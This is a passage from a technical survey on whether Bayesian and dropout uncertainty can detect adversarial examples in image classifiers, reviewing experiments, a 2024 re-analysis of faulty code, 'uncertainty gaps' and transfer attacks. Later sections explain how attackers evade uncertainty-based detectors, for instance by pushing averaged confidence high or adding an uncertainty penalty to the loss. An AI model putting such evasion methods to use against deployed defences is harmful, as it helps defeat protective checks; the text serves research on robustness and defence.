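An ordinary ReLU network becomes more confident as inputs move far from its training data. A Bayesian model should become less confident, because it averages plausible models that can disagree about unfamiliar inputs. In 2017 and 2018 several research groups argued that this disagreement would also expose attacks. They reasoned that adversarial inputs lie away from the natural data, that a Bayesian model is uncertain there, and that practical approximations, such as Monte Carlo dropout, keep enough of that uncertainty to detect the attacks. A system that abstains when its uncertainty exceeds a suitable threshold would therefore reject attacked inputs and still answer ordinary ones.

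Such a defence doesn't depend on how the attacker works. Smith and Gal stressed this advantage because it means that better uncertainty estimates would make models harder to fool as a side effect. But the conclusion holds only if all four steps are true, and researchers have found problems with each.

### Whether altered images leave the natural data

Very few of the possible grids of coloured pixels look like photographs. Researchers call this small set the manifold of natural images and picture it as a thin, curved surface inside the space of all grids. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that adversarial changes push images off this surface. They reasoned that moving along the surface can change what a picture really shows, whereas an adversarial change leaves the content as it was. The inference is loose, because an image can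 also move along the surface without changing its label, as when a photographed cat turns its head.

Testing it requires some measure of distance from natural images. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two pictures look, and modelling the probability of whole photographs is hard. Feinman and colleagues instead compared images by φ(x), the list of values in the network's last hidden layer. For an image x that the network assigns to class t, their density estimate is proportional to

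K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images of class t, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as neighbours. A high value means that, inside the network, x resembles the training images of its predicted class.

Five attacks on MNIST lowered this density for 90.5% to 98.5% of the images. On CIFAR-10 the range was 70.1% to 98.8%. Feinman and colleagues also followed a few digits through an attack step by step. The density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

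Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got the opposite result on CIFAR-10. They used an attack that searches for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, and 80% of the attacked images had a higher estimated density than their originals. The estimate is for the predicted class, so most attacked images resembled the wrong class's training images more closely than the originals had resembled the right class's. A detector that flags low density would flag the originals first. Adversarial images therefore don't always have low density. The two studies used different networks as well as different attacks, so they don't show which of these caused the difference in results.

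The density estimate relies on the network's internal values, which the attack manipulates, so a high density doesn't prove that the pixels form a natural photograph. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by making images whose density they could calculate. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers (here two) and decodes them back into an image. They defined a probability distribution over the codes for the digits 0, 1 and 4, then decoded 5,000 samples from it. When they altered these images to fool an ordinary classifier, the density fell on average, even while the digits still looked like the originals. But two numbers determine every image in this dataset, so almost any change to the pixels, including random noise, would lower the density.

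Results on MNIST can also mislead for a simpler reason: natural MNIST digits almost always have border pixels of exactly zero, and typical attacks make some of them slightly positive. Carlini and Wagner found that a detector based on principal components, the directions in which the images vary most and least, relied on this difference to separate attacked digits from natural ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where images have no blank border. A general statistical test for whether two sets of images come from the same distribution also failed to separate attacked from natural CIFAR-10 images, even with 10,000 of them. Any difference was too subtle for that test to detect, though one may still exist.

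Some adversarial inputs lie within the data distribution, so even perfect knowledge of the density would not reveal them. Gilmer and colleagues created a synthetic dataset in which each class fills the surface of a sphere evenly. They restricted an attack to that surface, where the density is as high as anywhere, and it still found errors. Gal and Smith replied that such errors arise because the network has not learned that rotating a point leaves its class unchanged. They then worked out what a model would need to have no adversarial examples, either on the data or away from it.

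### What an ideal Bayesian model would do

Their theorem covers a classifier with two classes whose output p(x), the averaged probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. Choose a small number t, such as 0.1, and call a prediction confident if p(x) is below t or above 1 − t. Gal and Smith count two things as adversarial: a confident prediction far from the training data, and a small change that turns a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. Assuming that no training image carries both labels, a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

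- It gives every training image probability 1 for its own class, and does the same for every transformed copy that should keep the label, such as a digit shifted sideways.
- Its mutual information exceeds H(t), the entropy of a prediction split t to 1 − t, everywhere outside a set of small balls, one around each of those images and copies.

The radius of each ball is small enough for the prediction to stay confident throughout. Continuity guarantees that such a radius exists.

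The proof relies on the earlier limit that mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which is never negative. Mutual information and predictive entropy are equal only when every individual model is completely certain.

If an input lies inside a ball, the model confidently predicts the label of the image at the centre. If it lies outside every ball, its mutual information is above H(t), so its predictive entropy is too. For t = 0.1, H(t) is 0.325 nats, and a two-class prediction has more entropy than this only when both probabilities are between 10% and 90%, so the prediction isn't confident. Every confident prediction therefore matches the label of a nearby training image or one of its copies.

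Gal and Smith say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that any such model exists. It also assumes high uncertainty everywhere outside the balls, which is most of what a defender wants to establish, so it mainly turns a question about attacks into a question about uncertainty. An attacker can still do harm by pushing a photograph out of its ball so that the system abstains, which the theorem doesn't count as an adversarial example.

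The condition on transformed copies keeps the result from being trivial. A model that recognised only its exact training images and was uncertain about everything else would have no adversarial examples, but it would be useless. On the spheres, a Bayesian network with rotation invariance built into its architecture needs one training point from each sphere to classify all other points on both. Without that invariance, it would abstain on nearly every point on both spheres.

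Real networks fall short of these conditions. Nobody can list every transformation that leaves the label of a photograph unchanged, so Gal and Smith treat high accuracy on test images as indirect evidence that a network has learned enough of them. Real data also contain ambiguous images, although they say the proof can accommodate these. They think the main difficulty is that practical approximations to the posterior don't make uncertainty rise fast enough away from the data. Their maps of dropout uncertainty show holes where it hardly rises at all. The requirement is severe because a network has to be certain about a new photograph of a cat, which may differ from every training photograph in most of its pixels, but uncertain about a training photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 8/255.

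Unfamiliar inputs also make models disagree only where the training data don't determine the answer. In the previous section's example, an attacker pushes a measurement that predicts the class to a value that almost no real image has. Every model that learned to use that measurement would treat the value as strong evidence for the wrong class, so the models would agree. If adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, then averaging over models trained on the same data may not reveal much disagreement.

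Gal and Smith's own experiments were more encouraging. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest practical method to exact inference, to train a small network on their synthetic digits. The network's mutual information was high where the known density was low. They then attacked it with the momentum iterative method (MIM), which takes many steps and carries part of each into the next. With a budget of 0.1, the attack changed the label of 14% of the images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. With double the budget, the attack succeeded on 32% of images against the Bayesian network and 97% against the ordinary one. The average entropy of the attacked images rose from 0.47 to 0.59 in the Bayesian network and fell from 0.45 to 0.03 in the ordinary one.

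However, that attack may have failed because each step used the gradient of a single, freshly sampled network. In 2024, Feng and colleagues instead attacked the loss of the averaged prediction and broke networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### Early detection experiments with approximate models

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large networks, so the practical case for detecting attacks by uncertainty depends on faster approximations. Studies of detection usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For an uncertainty score, this is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images tend to get lower uncertainty scores than unattacked ones.

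#### Dropout variance

Feinman and colleagues ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured how much the class probabilities varied. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is proportional to the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why it works as a substitute for mutual information. For the earlier pair of models with probabilities of 60/40 and 40/60, the variances add up to 0.02, and the mutual information is also about 0.02 nats.

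Whether an attack raised this variance depended on where the attack stopped. The table shows the share of attacked images with higher uncertainty than their originals.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Many steps, stopping when the label changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Many steps, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image near the class boundary, where switching off a few units can easily change the prediction. High uncertainty at that point may therefore reflect closeness to the boundary more than distance from natural data. When the attack continued into the wrong class's region on CIFAR-10, uncertainty was no higher than before for 96% of the images. An attacker can do this without knowing about the detector by running the attack for longer.

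Feinman and colleagues' detector combined dropout variance with the density estimate. Its AUC across all attacks combined was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on the SVHN house numbers. It reached 95.4% on the long-running CIFAR-10 attack, probably because the density estimate fell for 98.8% of those images. These were strong results for 2017, but the rule for combining the two scores was trained on examples of the same attacks, and every attack targeted only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner soon evaded the dropout score with an attack designed for it.

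#### Four kinds of Bayesian network

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) tested Monte Carlo dropout and three methods that learn an explicit distribution over the weights. They attacked all four on MNIST with one-step FGSM, averaging 100 sampled predictions to compute the gradient. Accuracy dropped quickly as the allowed perturbation grew, and uncertainty rose whether measured by predictive entropy, mutual information or the variation ratio (the share of sampled predictions that differ from the most common class). Uncertainty also rose when they built the attacks against a separate, ordinary network.

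Random noise had a similar effect on uncertainty, and Rawat and colleagues took this as a sign that Bayesian networks treat attacked images as far from the training data. They concluded that a detector could be based on uncertainty but didn't build one, so the study has no detection rates to compare with those of Feinman and colleagues. Feng and colleagues object that the study relied on a weak attack and on MNIST, where many defences work that fail elsewhere. The weak attack is the more serious problem, because in Feinman and colleagues' results the rise in uncertainty disappeared only under an attack with many steps, which Rawat and colleagues didn't try.

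Their tests on meaningless images also had mixed results. The networks were uncertain about uniform noise, as they should be if the argument is right. But when the noise had the same average brightness and spread as MNIST digits, at least one kind of network was highly confident, and the others behaved inconsistently.

#### Blending two digits

A useful detector also has to avoid flagging ordinary ambiguous images. Smith and Gal argued that mutual information can do this but predictive entropy can't, because only mutual information distinguishes ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

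They tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels of a 1 and a 7 lays one faint digit over the other, which looks like nothing in the training set. Compressing both digits with an autoencoder, averaging the codes and decoding the result usually gives a single digit that could be either a 1 or a 7. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. As the blend shifted from one digit to the other, mutual information stayed roughly constant when the codes were blended, but had a clear peak partway when the pixels were blended. Halfway blends of 3,000 pairs of digits from different classes showed the same difference between the two methods.

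The experiment supports using mutual information to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. It doesn't test whether mutual information can detect attacks, since nobody chose the blends to fool the network, and averaging pixels changes an image far more visibly than an attack does.

#### Cats and dogs

For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal took ResNet-50, a deep image network pretrained on ImageNet, and retrained its last layer to tell cats from dogs. They applied dropout only to that layer and used 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean ones and ones with random noise. The attack budgets were 5 and 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the AUC of each uncertainty score at the smaller budget, where "single pass" means the same weights with dropout switched off.

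| Attack | Entropy, single pass | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Many steps (basic iterative method) | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Many steps with momentum (MIM) | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Under the basic iterative method, an attacked image had higher entropy than an unattacked one only about 7% of the time. By this measure, the network was more confident on adversarial images than on natural ones. Rejecting low-entropy images instead would have given an AUC of 0.93. But that rule would also reject the network's most confident correct answers, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack earlier.

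Attacked images can have lower entropy but higher mutual information than natural ones. Suppose that all 20 passes give a hard but natural photograph probabilities of 70/30. Its entropy is 0.611 nats and its mutual information is zero. Now suppose that 19 passes give an attacked photograph a 99% probability for the wrong class, while the other pass is split 50/50. The entropy is only 0.150 nats, but the mutual information is 0.062. Smith and Gal explained their results similarly, suggesting that the dataset contained many pictures that were ambiguous to the network.

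They didn't claim dropout was a convincing defence by itself. An AUC of 0.73 means the score ranks an attacked image below an unattacked one about 27% of the time. They did say dropout made networks harder to attack, but in this experiment the basic iterative method changed the labels of more images with dropout on (90%) than with it off (76%).

#### The 2024 re-analysis

Feng and colleagues examined the code for the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three errors.

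One problem involved batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. During training it uses the average and spread of the current batch of images, and afterwards it should use fixed values. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately. Each group therefore went through a slightly different network, and the detector could have detected which group an image came from.

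Another error affected the noisy images. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This removed nearly all the detail and made the noisy images look alike, so their mutual information was very low. That made the detector's task easy, because many of the supposedly natural images automatically scored below the attacked ones. For example, if noisy images made up half of the comparison set and all of them scored below every attacked image, an overall AUC of 0.73 would require an AUC of only 0.46 against the clean photographs, slightly worse than chance.

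The remaining error weakened the attack. The network already produced probabilities, but the attack software treated them as logits and applied the softmax function again. A prediction of 99/1 became 73/27, so the loss that guided the attack was much flatter than it should have been. With two classes, the loss could not exceed about 1.31, however wrong the network was.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 10/255 and measured accuracy as the system rejected more of its most uncertain inputs. Accuracy would have risen if uncertainty exposed the attacks, but it stayed flat or fell, and mutual information did no better than total uncertainty. They did not recalculate the AUC, so the 0.73 has no corrected equivalent. The 0.07 for entropy came from the same faulty code and is no more reliable, although the CIFAR-10 results of Feinman and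 colleagues independently show that a long attack can lower uncertainty.

The errors don't affect the blending experiment, which used MNIST. They may affect a later test in which Gal and Smith followed the same cats-and-dogs procedure with a different network and reported an AUC of 0.63 for a single dropout model.

### When the attack itself lowers entropy

Uncertainty can also fail to expose an attack when the attacker optimises for a confident averaged prediction, because such a prediction limits mutual information. The same limit helps the defender in Gal and Smith's theorem.

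The ceiling is easy to calculate. If the averaged prediction gives one of K classes a probability of q, its entropy is largest when the other classes share the remainder equally:

MI ≤ H[p̄] ≤ H(q) + (1 − q) ln(K − 1)

where H(q) is the entropy of a split of q to 1 − q.

| Averaged confidence in the wrong class | Highest possible mutual information, 2 classes (nats) | Highest possible mutual information, 10 classes (nats) |
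|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| 95% | 0.199 | 0.308 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.010 |

If a system abstains when mutual information exceeds 0.3 nats, an attacker can guarantee an answer by raising the averaged confidence to only about 91% with two classes, or just over 95% with ten. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold or whether the system measures uncertainty by mutual information or predictive entropy, because high averaged confidence limits both scores.

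The defence can then work only if the individual models keep disagreeing, so that the attacker can't make the averaged prediction confident. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction works against this disagreement. Suppose it reduces the true class to an average of 1% over 20 dropout passes. The 20 probabilities add up to 0.2, so no pass can give the true class more than 20%, and with two classes every pass must give the wrong one at least 80%. Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network may have been especially vulnerable, because dropout affected only its retrained part. All 20 passes started from the same image features, so a change that corrupted those features would have affected every pass.

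A stricter threshold also rejects ordinary images, so it doesn't solve the problem. If two models assign probabilities of 70% and 90% to the correct class, their mutual information is 0.032 nats. To guarantee that the system rejects an attacked image with 99.9% averaged confidence, the threshold would have to be below 0.01 nats, and the system would then abstain on this correct prediction too.

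## Regions where the uncertainty estimate fails

To get past a system that abstains when unsure, an attacker needs an image that the system gets wrong while reporting low uncertainty. Smith and Gal called the regions where such images lie "uncertainty gaps", but they used the phrase only once, in a remark about future research, and didn't define it. The definition below is therefore an interpretation of their phrase.

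### An exact definition

With the score s(x) and threshold τ of selective prediction, and ŷ(x) for the predicted class, a classifier's uncertainty gap is the set

G(τ) = { x : s(x) ≤ τ, and either ŷ(x) is wrong or x has no correct label }

Raising the threshold τ can enlarge the gap but never shrink it. The gap also depends on which uncertainty score is used. Mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy, so at the same threshold, every input in the gap for entropy is also in the gap for mutual information.

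An attacker who can change a photograph x₀ by at most ε needs only one point within ε of x₀ where the uncertainty estimate fails, however small the region of failure is there. Invisible changes can't reach a large region of failure far from every photograph, but such a region matters for any system that must handle arbitrary inputs.

### Mapping the gaps of a dropout network

To look for such regions, Smith and Gal trained a variational autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit to two numbers, so that every training image became a point on a plane, with the classes in clusters. The autoencoder can decode any point on the plane into an image, even if no real digit lies nearby. They decoded points across the plane, ran each image through a dropout network trained on MNIST, and made a map with each point shaded by the mutual information of the predictions. A second map showed predictive entropy.

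Close to the data, the maps looked as the theory predicts. Between two clusters, such as where Smith and Gal blended the codes of two digits, entropy was high and mutual information was low. Farther out, where both measures should have risen, the maps had holes in which the decoder produced essentially nonsense and the network was very confident. They searched the plane and found a meaningless image that the network classified as a 2 with high confidence.

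Other large regions far from the data had high entropy but low mutual information, because the dropout passes all gave similarly uncertain predictions. A system that thresholds mutual information would accept images from these regions that an entropy threshold would reject. Mutual information, which Smith and Gal preferred for detecting attacks, therefore failed over a larger area than entropy did.

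The map covers very little of the input space, because the decoder's outputs form a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. An attack can move in any direction in that space, and most directions lead off the surface. The holes are therefore direct evidence of gaps among meaningless images, but they only weakly suggest gaps next to real digits. Smith and Gal also judged by eye which images were nonsense and did not report how much of the plane the holes covered.

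### Why dropout leaves holes

Their diagnosis starts from the fact that Monte Carlo dropout is a form of variational inference. It fits a simple distribution q over the weights to the true posterior p by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a discrete set of weight settings w is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) · ln( q(w) / p(w) )

Smith and Gal gave two reasons why the result understates uncertainty. First, the simple distribution q may be unable to match the shape of the posterior p. Second, the divergence penalises q heavily for putting probability where p has almost none, but much less for leaving out places where p has plenty, so the fit tends to settle on one mode, a single cluster of good weight settings, and miss the others.

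Suppose the posterior puts 49.5% of its probability on a group of weight settings A, 1% on a group B and 49.5% on a group C, and the approximation q can either put everything on A or spread itself equally over all three groups. The divergence is 0.70 if q uses only A and 0.91 if it spreads out, so variational inference picks A and leaves out about half of the posterior. Suppose the networks in A then classify a nonsense image as a 2 with 99% probability, while those in C classify it as a 7 with 99% probability. The mutual information is about 0.64 nats under the full posterior but zero under the approximation, because q samples only from A.

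Smith and Gal suggested that this might explain why dropout networks remain vulnerable, because attacks can exploit regions where they are mistakenly confident. As a simple fix, they proposed training several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooling all their passes into one sample. If the networks settle on different modes, some passes in the example above would come from A and others from C, and the disagreement would reappear.

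On the map, even a small ensemble removed some of the falsely confident regions. Smith and Gal made this comparison only visually and didn't test the ensemble against attacks. They also warned that the ensemble might not match the posterior. An ensemble weights its members equally, so it is a good approximation only if the posterior consists of many modes of roughly equal likelihood and training reaches each of them about equally often. They left to future research how to build attacks that target the falsely confident regions and how far ensembles can eliminate those regions.

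### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to particular images. Each case uses an ensemble of five networks and, for simplicity, only two classes with nonzero probability. The system answers if its score is at most 0.5 nats when the score is entropy, or at most 0.3 nats when it is mutual information.

| Input | Predictions of the five networks | Entropy | Mutual information | In the gap for entropy? | In the gap for mutual information? |
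|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit that could be a 1 or a 7 | All 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | No | Yes, if the label is wrong |
| Nonsense image | All 99% "2" | 0.056 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial image, networks disagree | Three 99% wrong, two 99% right | 0.674 | 0.618 | No | No |
| Adversarial image, all networks fooled | All 99% wrong | 0.056 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

A system that relies only on mutual information will classify an ambiguous digit, and if the writer was equally likely to have meant either of two digits, half of its answers will be wrong. Those errors fall inside the gap as defined, even though the networks correctly gave each digit a probability of 50%. A threshold on entropy would prevent them, but it would also cause the false alarms that worried Smith and Gal. A system could avoid both problems by using mutual information to flag attacks and entropy to decide whether to answer.

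The nonsense image is in the gap under either score. No digit would be correct, so the only acceptable response is to abstain. Adding networks from another mode may help if they label the image differently.

When the networks disagree enough about an adversarial image, the averaged prediction is wrong but the system abstains, as the defender wants. One disagreeing network may not be enough to trigger abstention, however. If nine of ten networks give the wrong class 99% probability and the tenth gives the right class 99%, the entropy is 0.34 and the mutual information is 0.29. Both are below their thresholds, so the system outputs the wrong class.

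If the image fools every network, nothing in their predictions distinguishes it from an easy image that they all classify correctly.

### Errors that networks share

An ensemble can correct an uncertainty estimate that fails because the approximation missed part of the posterior, but not one that fails because networks from every part of the posterior make the same mistake. Adding members brings the averaged prediction closer to the average over all the networks that training could have produced, which doesn't help if that average is confidently wrong.

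How often networks in an ensemble agree on a wrong label depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose that each of five networks gives a particular wrong label to 20% of attacked images. If the errors were independent, all five would agree on that label for only 0.03% of the images. The errors of networks trained on the same task are far from independent, as shown mainly by studies of whether attacks transfer from one network to another.

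*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) altered images to fool VGG-16, an image classifier, and tested them on other classifiers as well. When two networks both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance among 999 wrong labels. In the other 60% to 88% of cases they chose different wrong labels, so an ensemble of the two would have shown some disagreement. An attacker can try to reduce this disagreement by optimising for one wrong label on several networks at once. *Delving* and later work found that this also helps fool networks not used in the optimisation. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states that an example that fools five models is more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth.

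Networks can also share errors when their training differs fairly widely. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) trained one network on ordinary MNIST digits and 14 others on copies altered by different reversible transformations. FGSM and PGD examples made on one network generally had a high success rate against the rest. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, a significant fraction of which two models share. It also found that the models' decision boundaries lie close together even in directions unrelated to an attack.

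The useful but brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues described offer a reason. Because such features belong to the data distribution, even classifiers trained on entirely separate samples from it are likely to learn similar ones. If this account is right, computing the posterior exactly would not close these gaps. (Feng and colleagues' successful attacks on networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fit this reading.)

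Other researchers have qualified this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that robust features are more universal across networks than brittle ones. Attacks aimed at a chosen label transferred far better from a slightly robust classifier than from a standard one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that attacks transferred poorly between two networks of the same design with different learning objectives. One was trained on labels and the other by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image.

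That last result suggests that mixing networks trained on different objectives might make better ensembles, but the experiment measured how attacks affected each objective, not the uncertainty of a mixed ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found theoretical cases in which attacks don't transfer, so shared errors are common but not inevitable.

### Uncertainty as a guide for attackers

Uncertainty can also help an attacker fool an ordinary classifier that doesn't output an uncertainty estimate. Researchers have used it mainly to choose the direction of an attack and to account for what the attacker doesn't know about the target.

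#### Moving towards uncertain inputs

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, reasoned that a network makes more errors where it has seen little data, so pushing an image towards high uncertainty should produce a mistake. Their score U was the dropout variance that Feinman and colleagues had used to detect attacks, computed over 50 passes and averaged over the classes. Replacing the loss with U in FGSM gives

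x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ U)

Unlike the usual attack, this one doesn't need the true label. Tuna and colleagues also tried it in many small steps, stopping when the label changed, and then in a hybrid form that takes a step for each gradient:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ U) + α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

The attacks used only images that the networks had classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the MNIST digits.

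| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, loss | 47.3 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| One step, uncertainty | 47.8 | 62.7 | 69.8 |
| Many steps, loss | 82.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| Many steps, uncertainty | 75.7 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| Many steps, hybrid | 85.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

With one step, attacks that maximized only the uncertainty U did about as well as attacks that maximized the loss, but with many steps they were weaker on two of the three datasets. One reason may be that U doesn't always peak on the far side of the class boundary, so an attack that climbs towards the peak can stall before the label changes.

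The hybrid's advantage is harder to interpret. A pixel moves by 2α instead of α where the two gradients have the same sign, and doesn't move where the signs differ. On two MNIST images that Tuna and colleagues examined closely, the signs agreed for 693 and 639 of the 784 pixels. The hybrid was therefore mostly a loss attack with steps twice as long, and the comparison didn't include a loss attack with that step length. There is some evidence, from only one of the two images, that the extra direction matters. The highest loss for that image was 0.285 along the loss gradient but 0.811 along the uncertainty gradient, and only the uncertainty gradient led to a wrong label. However, computing each uncertainty gradient takes 50 passes through the network.

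Attacks that increase the model's uncertainty until the label changes don't search for regions where the uncertainty estimate fails. They tend to stop where uncertainty is high, so an uncertainty-aware system would probably reject the result. Tuna and colleagues tried a variant that moves back towards low uncertainty after crossing the decision boundary, but it succeeded less often.

In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021) used uncertainty to choose which pixels to change. They started from Smith and Gal's hypothesis that adversarial images lie where a model extrapolates without constraint. A second network, the mask model, learns to select parts of an image where the classifier's mutual information is high, and it is penalized for selecting too many pixels. The attack changes only those parts. An ordinary classifier has no mutual information to measure,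 so they trained an auxiliary model to add random variation to the values in the classifier's last hidden layer and computed mutual information from the resulting spread of predictions.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, both the usual attack and the masked one reduced accuracy from 92.2% to zero, but the masked attack was less visible because it changed 55.4% of values instead of 86.9%. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the masked attack was slightly weaker, leaving 33.3% accuracy instead of 30.6%. The main results don't include a random mask of the same size, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the uncertain pixels.

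#### Sampling the unknown target

The other approach improves transfer attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which the attacker builds the examples on their own model, the surrogate, without querying the target. The attack may fail if it exploits quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, treated this as a problem of epistemic uncertainty. Their attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data and roughly how strong its weight decay was, but not its weights, which depend on random starting values and on the random order of the training examples. To the attacker, the target is therefore approximately a random draw from the posterior. The best change δ is the one that minimises the true class's average probability over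 that posterior:

minimise E[ p(y | x + δ, θ) ] over all allowed δ, with θ drawn from p(θ | training data)

Here the attacker computes the averaged prediction of a Bayesian network. Gubri and colleagues sampled the network's weights using cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD). This method repeatedly raises the learning rate to move the network to a new mode, then lowers it, adds noise and saves several sets of weights from around that mode. Each step of an iterated attack uses the gradient of one saved network, so saving more networks doesn't slow the attack itself.

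On ImageNet, this surrogate reached a 94% success rate with 2.4 exaflops of training computation, while an ensemble of independently trained networks needed 11.6. A single cSGLD run was roughly equivalent to four to six such networks. The method also helped when the target's architecture was unknown. With four other architectures as surrogates and the same amount of training, success rates on five held-out ImageNet targets rose from 50–82% to 79–96%. An exception was VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 under the ‖η‖∞ limit, where cSGLD did no better than one ordinary network per architecture (45.2% against 45.6%). Four ordinary networks per architecture, with four times the training, reached 59.1%.

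Sampling several modes mattered here, as it did for Smith and Gal's map. On CIFAR-10, moving from the first mode to the second raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.6%, and further samples around the second raised it to 87.2%. Different modes help a defender find where networks disagree, but also help an attacker find errors the networks share. These success rates count only wrong labels and don't include the target's confidence, so we can't tell from them how many of the transferred images would also fall in an uncertainty gap.

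Two years later the same group moved away from the Bayesian explanation. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) trained an already trained ResNet-50 for five to ten more epochs at a high, constant learning rate, saving the weights four times per epoch. Attacking the saved networks in turn raised transfer to a separately trained ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 95.4%. Adding random noise to the original weights instead raised it to only 60.6%. Transfer to Inception v3, which has a very different architecture, rose from 5.3% to only 25.3%.

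They attributed this to the shape of the loss surface. Training with a high learning rate reaches weights where small changes barely alter the loss, and attacks on those networks find images at flatter peaks, where the loss also changes less as the pixels vary. Because the target's loss surface is somewhat shifted from the surrogate's, an image at a narrow peak can miss the target's corresponding peak, while an image at a broad peak is likely to stay on it.

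The next results fit both explanations. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) assumed that the posterior was a bell curve of equal width in every direction around one trained network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, sampling networks from this posterior raised average transfer to six other architectures from 43.1% to 57.4%, with no further training. Fine-tuning the network to keep its loss low under the worst nearby change of weights, which favours flat regions, raised the figure to 79.0%. Fitting the shape of the bell curve to the path of training added another 4.4 points. Flatness contributed more than a better approximation of the posterior, though the fine-tuned version still relied on sampling.

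Li, Guo and colleagues followed up with *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), which randomised the input as well as the weights because different networks may preprocess the same image differently. They reported average improvements over their earlier method of 19.14% on ImageNet and 2.08% on CIFAR-10, where there was less room to improve.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound on how well an adversarial example made on K sampled surrogate models transfers to the distribution they were drawn from. One term is the worst result in a small neighbourhood of the example, which favours flat minima, and another depends on the number of surrogates. The bound covers only that distribution, so it does not guarantee transfer to a quite different kind of target model.

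Other methods do not use a posterior. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) samples gradients at points near the image instead of sampling networks, and reports an average gain of more than 5% over the best competing method on most architectures. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) optimises the attack's starting point, the perturbation and the surrogate's weights together, on the grounds that tuning them separately tends to produce an attack that works only on the surrogate.

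## Attacks that fool the classifier and its uncertainty estimate

To get a wrong answer from a system that abstains when its uncertainty score s exceeds a threshold τ, an attacker who starts from an image x with true label y needs a change η such that

‖η‖ ≤ ε, ŷ(x + η) ≠ y, and s(x + η) ≤ τ

Any solution lies in the uncertainty gap G(τ), close to a real image. In 2018, Smith and Gal left open how to build attacks that exploit such gaps, although in 2017 Carlini and Wagner had defeated a detector based on dropout uncertainty.

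### When the two aims conflict

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why standard PGD can't solve this problem directly. Clipping enforces the limit on distance, but the uncertainty threshold adds a condition that depends on the network, and no simple operation moves an image back into the region that satisfies it. The usual workaround turns the condition into a penalty with a weight λ and minimises the sum

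L(x + η, t) + λ · s(x + η)

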